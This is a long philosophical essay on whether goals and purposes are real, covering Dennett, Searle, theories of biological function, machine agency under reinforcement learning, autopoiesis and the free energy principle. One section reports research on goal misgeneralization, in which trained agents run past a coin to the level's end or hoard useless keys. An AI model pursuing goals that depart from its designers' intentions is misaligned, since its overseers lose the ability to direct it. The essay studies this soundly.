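Goals may be aids to prediction without being mere fictions. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compared beliefs and desires to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity isn't a physical part of anything, but it is more useful to know about than "Dennett's lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that would contain every sock he had ever lost. You can define both points exactly, but only the centre of gravity helps explain how things move.

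Dennett used pictures of 900 black and white dots to explain what makes a pattern real. Sending such a picture one dot at a time takes 900 bits. If the picture has ten rows that all go ten black, ten white and so on, one short rule describes it. If 1% of the dots are wrong, the sender must also list the nine exceptions. Each takes ten bits, enough to number 1,024 dots, so the message is the rule plus about 90 bits. If every dot is as likely to be wrong as right, the rule saves nothing. He held that a pattern exists if there is a description shorter than the full list of dots, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

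He applied this to the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three neighbours on is on at the next step, and every other cell is off. That rule is the whole physics of this world. No cell ever moves, but some groups of five cells, known as gliders, seem to crawl across the grid. Mathematicians have proved that a general-purpose computer, which could play chess, could be built from gliders and similar patterns on a grid of about ten trillion cells.

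An observer could predict this chess player by applying Conway's rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. Or she could identify which groups of cells stand for which moves, and then work out White's best move. This shortcut would sometimes fail, perhaps because the program plays badly or a stray glider damages it, but it would work far too often for the patterns it relies on to be an illusion. Dennett contrasted this with astrology, whose followers also see detailed patterns in events. He remarked that people have got rich by selling those patterns to others, but nobody has by betting on them.

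The behaviour of real animals can also show that an interpretation is wrong, even if the interpreter favours it. Okasha describes an ant infected with a parasite, the liver fluke. By day the ant looks for food like any other. In the evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, which is what the fluke needs. A biologist who assumes that the ant is always pursuing its own survival and reproduction will wrongly predict what it does in the evening.

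So Dennett has a good case that goal talk describes something real, but it is less clear that the description is literally true, because a story about a bullying triangle is also shorter than a geometrical description of the film. Dennett's best answer is that the story predicts very little beyond those two and a half minutes. If someone had put a cardboard wall in front of the triangle during filming, it would not have looked for a way round. It would be harder to dismiss the idea that a video game character had goals if it did find a way round.

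Dennett also left the observer some choice about which beliefs and desires to attribute. He imagined two observers, Brown and Jones, with different theories of what a woman named Ella believes and wants. Each predicts her well and treats his failures as noise. Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown is right, Dennett argued, Jones may have been right just as often elsewhere, and there may be no deeper fact about which man has described her real desires. This is hard to accept about suicide, because it can be a fact that Ella decided to die even if Brown's success doesn't prove his whole theory. Dennett admitted that in the last moments the details would come to favour Brown strongly.

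Dennett never settled on a label for his position. *Is intentional ascription intrinsically normative?* quotes his 1987 summary of an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, beliefs and desires don't exist, although we can't do without them in practice. In 1991 he called his view a mild realism, but left readers to decide whether it was realism at all. Researchers have since developed formal measures based on the link between goals and prediction.

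### Searle's distinction

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the philosopher John Searle drew a sharp distinction between features that are intrinsic to the world and features that are observer-relative, which he thought Dennett had blurred. A stone has its mass whatever anyone thinks of it, but it is a paperweight only because someone uses or regards it as one. Searle held that functions are also observer-relative. The heart really pumps blood, but we call pumping its function because we already value survival.

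Searle drew a similar distinction for mental states. When I am thirsty, I really want water, but when I say that my lawn is thirsty, I mean only that it behaves a bit like something that wants water. On this view, the chess computer wants to win only in the way that the lawn wants water. He thought that without this distinction we would have to credit everything with a mind, since water running downhill also behaves *as if* it were trying to reach the bottom.

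Searle went further and argued that even being a computer is observer-relative. The molecules in a wall move in so many ways that, under some interpretation, the wall is running a word processor. If so, the chess player in the Game of Life might exist only because someone decides which cells count as a queen. Dennett's test distinguishes the two cases. An observer who knows how to read the cells in the Game of Life can predict moves that have not yet happened, whereas matching the wall's molecules to a program predicts nothing, because it requires knowing beforehand how they all moved.

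The success of the intentional stance is therefore an intrinsic fact by Searle's standard. The chess computer tends to reach positions in which it wins, whatever anyone thinks of it. Searle can still deny that this tendency is enough for wanting to win, but the distinction between having mass and being a paperweight doesn't explain why. He needs a separate account of what makes a want intrinsic, and he bases it on consciousness.

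### Who interprets the interpreter?

People usually predict things for a reason. A chess player works out the computer's best move because she wants to beat it. So if every goal needs an interpreter, her goal of winning needs one too. Suppose a spectator acts as her interpreter by predicting her moves. He also has a reason for predicting, perhaps a bet on the game, so he needs an interpreter as well.

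If this chain never ends, each member has a goal only if another does, and that condition is never met. If the player and the spectator interpret each other, neither can begin until the other already has. The player cannot solve this by interpreting herself, because her interpreting would need a goal, which that same interpreting would have to supply. James's "commenting intelligence" avoids the problem only because James thought that what a conscious being wants is already an end.

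The objection refutes the claim that *every* goal needs an actual interpreter. It doesn't apply to Kant, who did not question human purposes, or to a projectivist who says only that we project goals onto tadpoles and engines. Searle can also avoid it, since he held that observers' attitudes are intrinsic.

Dennett's 1971 statement is vulnerable because it makes a thing an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour. His later view gives him a reply, since it requires only that the pattern exist, not that anyone find it. The player has the goal of winning because anyone who treated her as wanting to win *would* predict her moves well. Interpreters are then just more systems whose behaviour has such patterns. Dennett thought that even his Martians would have to see themselves as agents, since they observe things and make predictions.

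This reply works, but it gives the interpreter only a small role. Whether the player has a goal then depends on her behaviour and on what she would do in other circumstances. An observer can still choose between rival patterns, as Brown and Jones do, but he doesn't create them. Dennett's account also faces a difficulty that behaviourists faced. Taylor's driver knows that he plans to brake before he does anything that reveals it. Dennett would have to say that the plan consists in what the driver would do next, or would say if someone asked him.

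The regress is a weaker objection to projection than to prediction, because people can see a goal without having a purpose in doing so. Heider and Simmel's viewers probably didn't see a bully in order to achieve anything. A bold projectivist could therefore say that human goals, too, exist only in such involuntary reactions. But he explains our reaction to the tadpole by saying that its growth looks like the conscious pursuit of a goal, and if nobody ever really pursues a goal, it is hard to say what the growth looks like.

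The ethologist David McFarland denied that even human behaviour is really goal-directed. According to Okasha, McFarland thought natural selection has programmed us with the delusion that it is, and apparently reached this view because he didn't believe in mental representations at all. But a delusion is a false belief, and a belief represents the world as being a certain way, so McFarland needs some other account of what the delusion is.

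### Animals that nobody sees

Suppose a burrowing animal lives on a planet that nobody will ever visit or hear of. A flood blocks the entrance to its burrow, and it digs another way in. If a goal requires an actual interpreter, the animal isn't trying to get into its burrow, unless it interprets itself. It would acquire that goal if an astronaut landed nearby, watched it and took it to be trying to get in, even if its digging didn't change.

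Some things do depend on people in this way. A gold disc on that planet isn't money, but it would become money if enough people arrived and accepted it. Their acceptance would explain new behavior, such as a shopkeeper handing over bread for the disc, whereas the astronaut's opinion explains nothing about the digging.

Kant would say that we must judge the unseen animal as if it had purposes, but that we can't know whether it does. A projectivist could say that the animal has goals because it would strike us as having them if we saw it. This is better than saying that it has no goals until the astronaut sees it, but it attributes goals to too many things, because Heider and Simmel's cardboard triangle also strikes nearly everyone as having them.

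Dennett can say that the animal is trying to get into its burrow, since that hypothesis would predict where it digs if anyone were there to use it. His definition mentions observers in the way that the definition of "poisonous to humans" mentions humans. A berry on that planet may be poisonous to humans although no human will ever eat it, and on Dennett's later view the animal's goals are more like the berry's toxicity than like money.

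## Can a machine have purposes of its own, or only its maker's?

A torpedo may chase a ship whether or not anyone is watching, but one can still say that sinking ships is the navy's purpose, not the torpedo's. A purpose is derived if a thing has it only because its maker or user does. Many philosophers think machines have only derived purposes.

Dennett rejected this view, but he described a case that fits it well. The coin detector in an American drinks machine accepts quarters. Occasionally it accepts a slug, a worthless metal disc, and we say it has made a mistake. The quarter-balboas that Panama minted between 1966 and 1984 came from the same stock as American quarters, and a standard detector can't tell them apart. If a drinks company ships the machine to Panama to take quarter-balboas, accepting an American quarter becomes the mistake. Nothing inside the detector has changed, so what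 counts as a mistake must depend on what people want from it.

People seem different from machines, because a thirsty man still wants water when he gets a new employer. The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle that our thoughts, unlike a machine's states, are about things no matter how anyone uses those thoughts.

But human purposes must have come from somewhere. Justin Garson notes that a camera malfunctions when it can't do what its manufacturer made it for, and asks what could take the manufacturer's place in nature. Several philosophers have answered that a thing's history can.

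### What the past can supply

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. We have hearts because they pump blood, not because they make a thumping sound, so pumping is their function. A coffee machine has a filter because filters hold back the grounds. Wright's formula covers both cases because it applies whether a designer or natural selection put the thing there.

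Wright's idea doesn't require a cause that comes after its effect, because the filtering that earlier kidneys did can explain why kidneys exist now. Peter Godfrey-Smith reports that philosophers have converged since 1973 on a view with this idea at its core, and he considers this real progress.

However, the formula is too broad. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) cites a counterexample from Christopher Boorse, in which a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak is there because of what it does, but poisoning people is not its function.

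Ruth Millikan avoids this by defining function in terms of copying. On her definition, a thing has the proper function F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F partly because of features it shares with them, and if it exists because they did F. The leak is not a copy of anything, so it has no proper function. A frog's habit of snapping at dark moving specks does have one, because frogs inherited it from ancestors that fed themselves this way. A frog that swallows a lead pellet has therefore made a mistake, even if all its nerves work normally.

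Millikan's definition also suggests that the thermostat beside the match has failed to do what it is for. Factories keep making thermostats because earlier ones kept rooms warm, not because they kept their own sensors warm.

Millikan adds that a new thing can derive a function from whatever produced it. If a cuttlefish settles on a chequered tile and forms a pattern that no cuttlefish has shown before, the pattern is for hiding because the mechanism that made it is for hiding. A newly invented tool could get its function from its inventor's planning in the same way.

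A function is still not a goal. The heart has a function but isn't trying to do anything, and Babcock reports Wright's own remark that a chair has a function but no goals, because it can't act. Fred Dretske thought that learning makes the difference. As Butlin sets out his theory, a system acts when it meets three conditions:

1. It has inner states of some type R that are correlated with a feature E of its surroundings.
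2. It learns to produce behaviour B when it is in R.
3. It learns this partly because R is correlated with E.

Suppose a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Red pellets put its visual system into a certain state, and the bird learns to peck when that state occurs. Dretske held that the state now represents red pellets, and that the bird pecks because of what the state represents. A thermostat also has an inner state that goes with cold and turns on the heating, but an engineer connected that state to the heating, whereas the bird's state came to cause pecking through the bird's own experience.

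Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between learning, when the state is still acquiring its meaning, and the later period, when the bird can make mistakes. He questioned whether anything marks the end of learning. Dennett objected that evolution also works by trial and error, so it should be able to do whatever learning does. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to. Dretske accepted that such unlearned behaviour involves no beliefs or desires. His position is consistent, but it makes the chick more like the thermostat than it seems.

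### The robot and the sleeper

In 1987 Dennett used a thought experiment to attack the distinction between derived purposes and a thing's own purposes. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to lie unconscious in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule needs power and protection for four hundred years. You could build a fixed installation, but someone might put a road through the site. So you put the capsule inside a giant robot, which you design to look for energy and avoid danger.

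Because you will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans. Other sleepers may have robots that compete with yours for energy and water, so yours must also work out when to cooperate. Some of its projects may take a century. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon its mission.

If machines have only derived purposes, this robot has none of its own, however well it plans. Dennett then pointed out that Richard Dawkins had described people and other animals as survival machines for their genes. We want food and company because these wants helped our ancestors pass on their genes. If the robot's purposes are derived because of where they came from, ours are too. Genes cannot design anything, so Dennett traced our purposes back to natural selection.

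He concluded that we have no purposes of the underived kind that Searle and Fodor claimed for us, but not that our purposes are unreal. He also thought that the purpose of our inner states can be as indeterminate as Ella's desires were in the case of Brown and Jones.

Natural selection intends nothing, so it has no purposes to pass on to us. Dennett replied that selection responds to reasons without representing them. His reply explains how useful traits spread, but it doesn't show that selection has a purpose. Our purposes therefore don't derive from selection in the way that a torpedo's derive from its designers.

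Dennett's parallel fails on this point, but that doesn't help his opponents much. If human purposes arose from a process that had no purposes, a purpose need not come from an earlier one. And having a maker with purposes doesn't prevent a thing from having its own. For example, a couple may have a child so that someone will take over the farm, but the child may want to go to sea.

In *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, Nanay (2006) challenges Dennett's parallel between minds and machines on biological grounds. A programmer's design is enough to explain what a program is for. For the parallel to hold, natural selection must explain just as fully what a part of the mind is for, and Nanay gives two reasons to doubt that it can.

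Elliott Sober argued that selection only removes things. Suppose a mother acquires a useful trait by mutation and passes it to her daughter, while the mother's brother lacks the trait and dies young. The daughter has the trait because of the mutation and inheritance, and would have had it even if her uncle had lived. Nanay notes that this argument is controversial, and that even if it succeeds, selection may still explain why the trait is common.

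The other reason is that selection acted on our ancestors' hearts, so it explains what your heart is for only if yours is the same kind of thing as theirs. If they are the same kind because they have the same function, the explanation is circular. Shape can't define the kind, since fish hearts and deformed hearts are still hearts. Common descent can't either, because an eagle's wing is descended from an amphibian's foreleg but isn't a foreleg. One could count only recent ancestors, but Nanay thinks that deciding how recent means asking when the function changed, which makes the explanation circular again.

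The circularity seems avoidable. A biologist can record that the eagle's ancestors whose forelimbs flapped well began to leave more offspring than those whose forelimbs walked well, without calling either activity a function. In any case, Nanay says his argument doesn't show that computers cannot think.

Nahas thinks the comparison is backwards. An artefact is for something because it contributes to some agent's goal, so artefacts can't explain what it is to be an agent. He seems right about knives. But applying this to the sleeper's robot assumes that the robot isn't an agent. If the robot builds a pump to cool the capsule, it is natural to say that the pump is for cooling because the robot needed it.

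### Is training a history of the right kind?

The sleeper designs the robot's abilities in advance. Engineers can also train a machine by letting a procedure adjust its internal settings according to how well it does. Dretske told Dennett that a machine might acquire purposes of its own this way, though it couldn't have them when it was created. Butlin finds it striking that in 1993 Dretske nevertheless called genuine artificial intelligence impossible, because he thought nothing could be both artificial and a product of learning.

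Butlin argues that only some kinds of training are enough to give a machine goals. AlexNet, a network from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it produces a label for a picture, a procedure compares that label with the correct one, and small adjustments make the correct label more likely next time. Eventually, some inner pattern produces the label "panda", and training has given it that effect because the pattern goes with pandas. AlexNet thus meets Dretske's conditions, yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Butlin thinks that, like a heart, it has a function but no goal.

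He contrasts this with reinforcement learning, in which nobody gives the system correct answers. It receives a numerical reward after each action, and its actions affect what it faces next. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow each action in each situation. After every step it corrects the estimate using

error = reward + γ × (estimated value of the best next action) − (present estimate),

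where γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose γ is 0.9, all estimates start at 0, and the system corrects each error completely. Opening a door earns nothing, but behind it is a coin worth 10 points. On the first run, the estimate for opening the door stays at 0 because the estimate for taking the coin is still 0. The system then takes the coin and raises the estimate for that action to 10. On the second run, the error for opening the door is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, which raises that estimate to 9. The system will now open the door rather than press a button that earns 3 points and leads nowhere.

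Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental, since the system opens the door because of what this makes possible later. Perry had found this missing from the furnace, which does not burn *because* burning warms the house. Butlin counts something as an agent if it has learned to produce its outputs selectively, through a process sensitive to how they contribute to reward over a whole episode.

Butlin's account of agency excludes some systems that behave exactly like agents. A network could be trained to copy every move of a reinforcement learner, using the same kind of training as AlexNet. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because its training only compared its moves with the correct ones and didn't take their consequences into account. A program that plans well using a map from its programmer isn't an agent either, because it hasn't learned anything. A reinforcement learner still counts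 as an agent after its training ends.

He also denies that language models are agents if they have only learned to predict the next word of existing texts, because their outputs during that training don't affect their later inputs. He mentions InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI further trained by reinforcement learning to give answers people liked, but does not say whether it is an agent. It seems much closer to being one, because each word it writes becomes part of its next input and the reward depends on the whole answer.

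Engineers choose a machine's reward, much as evolution determined that the bird would like the taste of red pellets. If learning gives the bird purposes of its own even though it didn't choose what it finds rewarding, then the engineers' choice of reward doesn't show that the machine's purposes are only theirs.

### The coin and the wall

A trained system may also do something that its designers neither wanted nor rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles skilfully, but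 generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Here the designers' goal and the reward agreed, since both concerned the coin, but the learned behaviour departed from both. The reward can also depart from the designers' goal, as it would have if they had rewarded distance travelled instead. Langosco and colleagues considered whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply going right, and further experiments favoured going right.

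The agent did much better when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find it anywhere in the level.

On the historical theories, the purpose of the original agent's running right seems to be to get the coin. Running right survived training because it led to the coin, and a run that reached the wall without the coin would have earned nothing. On this view, the agent that runs past the coin is like the frog that swallows a lead pellet. Judged by its behaviour, though, the agent is achieving its goal.

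The human case favours judging purposes by behaviour. Langosco and colleagues point out that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people tend to care more about things like food and love. We don't say that a couple who use contraception are failing to get what they want. Their evolutionary history explains why they have their desires, but it doesn't determine what those desires are for.

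The same gap can arise within learning, so a defender of Dretske cannot avoid it by replying that people get their goals from learning and not from evolution. In another of the team's experiments, an agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. The agent had learned to collect keys as a means to opening chests, and it kept collecting them when they no longer served that purpose, much as a miser collects money.

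Past rewards can also fail to determine a machine's goal. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The rewards had not favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from how the network learns.

*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that, like the original agent, received rewards only in levels with the coin at the right. It continued learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, without any information about rewards there, and came to pursue the coin. The same kind of reward led to different goals because the agents learned in different ways.

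A machine can depart from its designer's wishes without having a purpose of its own. A knife with a bent blade always cuts to the left, but it isn't trying to. Langosco and colleagues therefore require that an agent's path be more probable if the agent is pursuing some reward than if it is just a device following an arbitrary rule. Unlike the knife, the CoinRun agent finds its way past varied obstacles in levels it has never seen.

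If going right is a goal at all, the agent didn't borrow it, because its makers never had that goal. Someone who thinks that machines have only borrowed purposes must therefore say that this agent has no purpose when it runs past the coin, and must give some other reason for saying so, such as that the agent isn't alive or doesn't feel anything.

### A duplicate with no past

Philosophers use the name "swampman" for a perfect replica of a living adult that emerges by chance from a swamp. He has never learned anything and no selection process produced him, so the historical theories have the odd consequence that he has no purposes yet, even as he walks around a puddle to reach the road. Butlin accepts this and says that swampman would not immediately be an agent.

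In the machine version, a fault fills part of a computer's disk with random numbers that happen to match exactly the settings of a trained CoinRun agent. The same disk holds an ordinary copy of the agent. Both files would produce exactly the same play, so an engineer who mixed them up could never find out which was which. But on Butlin's account only the ordinary copy has goals, because only its numbers came from training.

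A defender can answer that history often matters without leaving a trace. For example, a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery. This answer is reasonable for functions, because swampman's heart pumps even if pumping is not yet its function, so he is no worse off.

The idea that a creature needs a certain history is much harder to accept about goals. Swampman walks around the puddle because of the state of his brain, just as the original man would. If someone blocks his way, he tries another, and if someone asks where he is going, he tells them. If he feels thirsty, it would be strange to say that he can't want a drink until he has learned something. History can explain why a creature has its goals, but it doesn't seem necessary for having them.

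*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defends a definition that avoids this problem. It holds that the essential property of an agent, natural or artificial, is the ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. Swampman has this ability from the start. So does a planning program whose programmer supplied its map, although Butlin excludes such programs. A simple Q-learner has learned which actions are rewarded but has no model of what they lead to, so it would probably not count as an agent, although Butlin says it does. Butlin's later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), leaves some room for agreement. It treats agency as having several forms, and argues that learners which use a model to search ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

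The definition fits swampman better than the historical theories do, but modelling outcomes is not enough for having a goal. A weather program could predict what would happen if someone seeded the clouds, without preferring rain to sunshine. Something must also make one outcome better for the system. In a planning program, that may just be a number that a programmer typed in. Drinking is better for swampman regardless of anyone's choices, because he will die without water.

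## Are living things directed to ends in a way machines are not?

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that every living thing, even a single cell, has needs like swampman's need for water, and that no machine that runs on feedback has them. If he was right, survival may be an end, and not just an outcome, even for a creature without a mind.

In *A Critique of Cybernetics*, an essay from the early 1950s about the work of Wiener and his colleagues, Jonas concluded that cybernetics had failed to account for purpose (Sachs 2023, *Naturalized Teleology*). He imagined a torpedo with a human pilot. Her purpose is to hit a ship, and the torpedo is her instrument. An engineer then replaces her with sensors and a regulator that works the rudder. Jonas denied that the regulator takes over her purpose, since it is just another mechanical part, and he saw no reason why the whole torpedo should acquire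 a purpose either.

The example proves little by itself, because a frog's nerve cells don't have the purpose of catching flies either, yet the frog may have it. Jonas's more important claim was that the torpedo has no needs. It can lie idle in a store for years, whereas an animal that does nothing starves. An animal survives only by constantly replacing the matter in its body. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom", because an organism doesn't depend on any particular atoms but can't stop taking in new ones. An engine also takes in fuel, but the fuel passes through an engine that was already there, whereas food becomes part of the animal.

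### A cell that makes itself

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described this feature of life more exactly and named it autopoiesis, or self-production. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, define an autopoietic system as a network of processes that make components. These components must keep regenerating the network and make the system a unit distinct from its surroundings. In a cell, metabolism produces the membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that metabolism needs.

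Maturana and Varela at first held that living systems are purposeless, and that purposes belong to an observer's description of them. A handout from the Oxford Philosophical Society notes that Varela had reversed this position by 2002, when he and Andreas Weber argued that a cell has two purposes of its own. One is to maintain itself. The other follows from the first, because things in the cell's surroundings come to matter to it when they help or harm its survival. Sucrose is just a molecule, they argued, until a bacterium swims toward it and uses it to stay alive. Kant had thought we can only judge organisms as if they had purposes, but Weber and Varela believed biology could now show that the purposes are real.

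The argument from self-production to a norm, a standard that the cell can meet or fail to meet, goes roughly like this:

1. A bacterium's parts don't last. Its proteins break down and its membrane leaks.
2. The bacterium can repair itself only with energy and raw materials, and it gets both from sugar.
3. To get sugar it uses other parts, such as the filaments that drive it through the water and the proteins that let sugar in.
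4. Those parts wear out too, and they exist only because the cell keeps making them.
5. If the bacterium swims away from sugar for long enough, it loses the parts that it swims with.

Barandiaran and Rama describe the last stage of the argument in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. The parts of an organism depend on one another, and a part's function is what the others depend on it to do. The heart's function is to pump because the liver, the lungs and the heart itself would fail if it didn't. The rest of the body also determines how fast it should pump at a given moment. A part that doesn't perform its function has therefore failed by a standard that comes from the organism, not from a maker or an observer.

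The bacterium *Escherichia coli* shows what this adds to feedback. It swims in a straight line, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, so it drifts toward the source. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that it also swims toward some chemicals that it can't use as food. Like the thermostat beside the match, it responds to its receptors rather than to nourishment.

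But we can now call this a mistake for a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's wishes. The bacterium's receptors and motors will stop working unless it finds something it can use, and that need is a reason to prefer one description of what it is doing. A stored target or a sensor reading could not provide such a reason. The thermostat will last about as long whether the room is warm or freezing, so nothing in it gives us a reason to prefer the owner's description to the technician's.

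### Flames and whirlpools

A candle flame also keeps itself going by melting the wax it burns. The melted wax climbs the wick, and if the flame gets too weak to melt more, it goes out. A whirlpool likewise keeps drawing water into the pattern that makes it a whirlpool. If self-maintenance is enough for having ends, flames and whirlpools seem to have them.

Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich tried to answer this objection in 2017 with what they call the organisational account. It rests on constraints, which limit what a process can do, as a pipe limits where water can go. Sachs explains that a system is closed in the relevant sense if each of its constraints depends on another constraint in the system and also helps to maintain one. For example, a cell's membrane keeps its enzymes together, and the enzymes make the material of the membrane. The dependence among these constraints forms a closed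 loop, even though energy and matter still flow in and out of the cell.

Mossio and Bich argue that a system has an end of its own when its activity helps create the conditions the whole loop needs to run. A flame doesn't pass this test, because it makes neither the wick nor the candle that channels the wax. People provide both, just as they provide the bath and plughole that shape a whirlpool in bathwater. Sachs thinks this account succeeds where cybernetics failed. A missile's loop carries signals through a fixed structure, whereas an organism's loop builds the structure.

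Babcock doubts that this keeps ends out of the inanimate world. He complains that Mossio and Bich give no example of how the two levels, the flow and the constraints, work together in an organism. He also points out that they allow that flames and hurricanes might contribute to their own maintenance, in which case they would have ends, though of a radically different kind from those of organisms. Babcock thinks Mossio and Bich should accept this and say that ends come in degrees.

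He seems right that the line isn't sharp. A large forest fire produces some of the conditions it needs by drawing in wind and drying out the trees ahead of it. A bacterium doesn't produce all the conditions it needs, since it makes neither sugar nor seawater. Sachs himself says in a note that it isn't entirely clear why adding more constraints should make the difference. Bedau's pendulum example raised a similar doubt about whether complexity can create a goal.

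### Better and worse

Ezequiel Di Paolo found a different gap in the theory in 2005. A system either produces itself or doesn't, so autopoiesis alone distinguishes only between being alive and being dead. It can't explain how a cell could be ill, or how one place could be better for it than another if it survives in both. Di Paolo therefore added a requirement he called adaptivity. An adaptive system in effect detects whether its condition is heading toward the limit of what it can survive, and acts to turn back before reaching it.

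Suppose two cells each hold 10 units of energy, use 1 unit a minute and die at zero. In poor water each takes in only half a unit a minute, so its energy falls by half a unit a minute and would run out in 20 minutes. The first cell carries on as before and dies. The second changes direction after its energy has fallen for five minutes, to 7.5 units, and may find richer water. Both cells produce themselves until they die, but only the second responds to its worsening conditions.

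Adaptivity separates the bacterium from the flame more convincingly than counting constraints does. A flame needs wax, but when wax runs short, the flame shrinks and does nothing to find more. A bacterium regulates what it does, and its existence depends on how well it does so, whereas a thermostat's existence doesn't depend on the results of its regulation.

This is probably the strongest case for ends without a mind, and it requires both regulation and a need. Without a need, a regulating system has the same problem as the thermostat. Nor is a need enough to make something an end if nothing regulates it. Sailors with scurvy needed vitamin C, but they weren't pursuing it, since nobody had heard of it and their bodies had no way of seeking it out.

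### Must and ought

James could accept all of this and still ask what makes survival more than an outcome. He had already allowed that *if* a frog is to survive, its organs must work in a certain way. Similarly, a rumour must frighten people to keep spreading, but it doesn't follow that it ought to frighten anyone.

Defenders of the organisational account have a good reply to part of this. James said that an onlooker could equally work out how the frog's organs would have to behave for it to die. But the proteins in the frog's tongue are there today because the frog caught flies last week and used them to rebuild itself, not because they will help the maggots that eat its corpse. So the onlooker's choice of survival as the standard isn't arbitrary. The frog's activities explain why there is still a frog, and that explanation doesn't depend on its ancestors, as Millikan's functions do, or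 on anyone's interests.

This reply supports the claim that survival is the frog's end more than the claim that the frog *ought* to survive. A goal can be an end even if it ought not to be pursued, as when the archer aims at his neighbour. But the reply assumes that what a system needs and regulates itself to get is one of its ends, even if the system doesn't want anything. Someone who agrees with James that only wanting creates an end will say that the organisational account explains very well why frogs last but doesn't show that survival is their end.

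Jonas went further, holding that life says yes to itself, and Weber and Varela followed him in writing that self-production is "already and inevitably a self-affirmation". But the loop shows only that the cell produces itself. Affirming something normally means taking a view of it, and a cell can rebuild its membrane without doing that.

Jonas didn't think anyone could derive the affirmation from physics. He imagined an observer who knew all the laws of physics and could calculate the path of every particle. He thought this observer would see matter passing through a region of space but never notice an organism there with something at stake. We notice, in his view, because we are alive and know from our own experience what it is to need something. Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward called this reasoning anthropomorphic, because it takes what people know about themselves and applies it to everything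 alive. They added that Varela, Di Paolo and the philosopher Evan Thompson treat the underlying processes as purposive from the beginning, rather than explaining how purposes arise from processes that have none.

The charge seems fair when Jonas is used as evidence about bacteria. Knowing what hunger is like may help someone notice that a starving dog needs food, but it can't show that a starving bacterium is concerned about anything. The organisational account doesn't depend on such knowledge, which is why Sachs prefers it as a basis for science.

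The philosopher Barrett finds a related ambiguity in what Weber and Varela mean by value. The original theory of autopoiesis excluded only what would destroy the system. This doesn't imply that the system positively values some things within those limits, and Barrett thinks that even adding adaptivity leaves unclear whether it does. Di Paolo's second cell turns back at 7.5 units, but a cell that turned back at 5 might survive just as well, and the cell's needs don't determine which response is right.

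### Persistence as prediction

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a principle that seems to describe the pursuit of survival mathematically. The *free energy principle* starts from the observation that a system which lasts spends most of its time in a limited range of states. A frog, for example, is nearly always moist. If p is the probability of an observation, given the kind of thing the system is, its *surprisal* is

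surprisal = −ln p.

If a live frog's skin is moist 99% of the time, moist skin has a surprisal of about 0.01. If its skin is dangerously dry one time in 10,000, dry skin has a surprisal of about 9.2. A frog that jumps back into the pond therefore moves from a surprising state to an unsurprising one.

An organism can't usually calculate surprisal directly, because many hidden causes might have produced what its senses register. The principle therefore uses a quantity called variational free energy:

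free energy = surprisal + error in the system's estimate of those causes.

The error is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprisal. A system can lower its free energy by improving its estimate or by acting to change what it senses. According to the free energy principle, anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings can be described as if it were lowering its free energy.

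The words "as if" matter because a marble rolling down into a bowl also lowers its surprisal, since it spends nearly all its time near the bottom. The probabilities also depend on what one takes the system to be. Dry skin is surprising for a live frog but ordinary for a dead one. Whoever applies the formula must first make the choice James left to his onlooker, and decide that the thing on the road is a live frog in trouble rather than something on its way to becoming a dead frog.

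Keeping up a boundary distinguishes a live frog from a corpse, but not from a rock, which keeps its boundary for millions of years. The bare principle is therefore a much more exact restatement of James's hypothesis about what has to happen if something is to last, but it doesn't turn that hypothesis into an end.

Defenders of the free energy principle can also distinguish between systems that only reduce free energy from moment to moment and systems that model the future and choose actions by comparing the free energy they expect from each. On this view, a person can have goals but the weather can't. This is a real difference inside the systems and doesn't depend on an observer. However, it comes from modelling the results of actions, not from persistence, and a chess program models the results of its moves without keeping itself going.

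### The octopus that stops eating

A female octopus stops feeding after she lays her eggs, guards them, and dies around the time they hatch. In 1977 Jerome Wodinsky removed a pair of small glands near the eyes of brooding females. The females abandoned their eggs, began eating again and lived longer.

These glands depend on the rest of the octopus's body, as the organisational account requires, but they help to kill it. Few biologists would say that an octopus who starves beside her eggs is doing something wrong. Yet if her own survival is the standard for everything she does, the glands are a defect and Wodinsky cured it.

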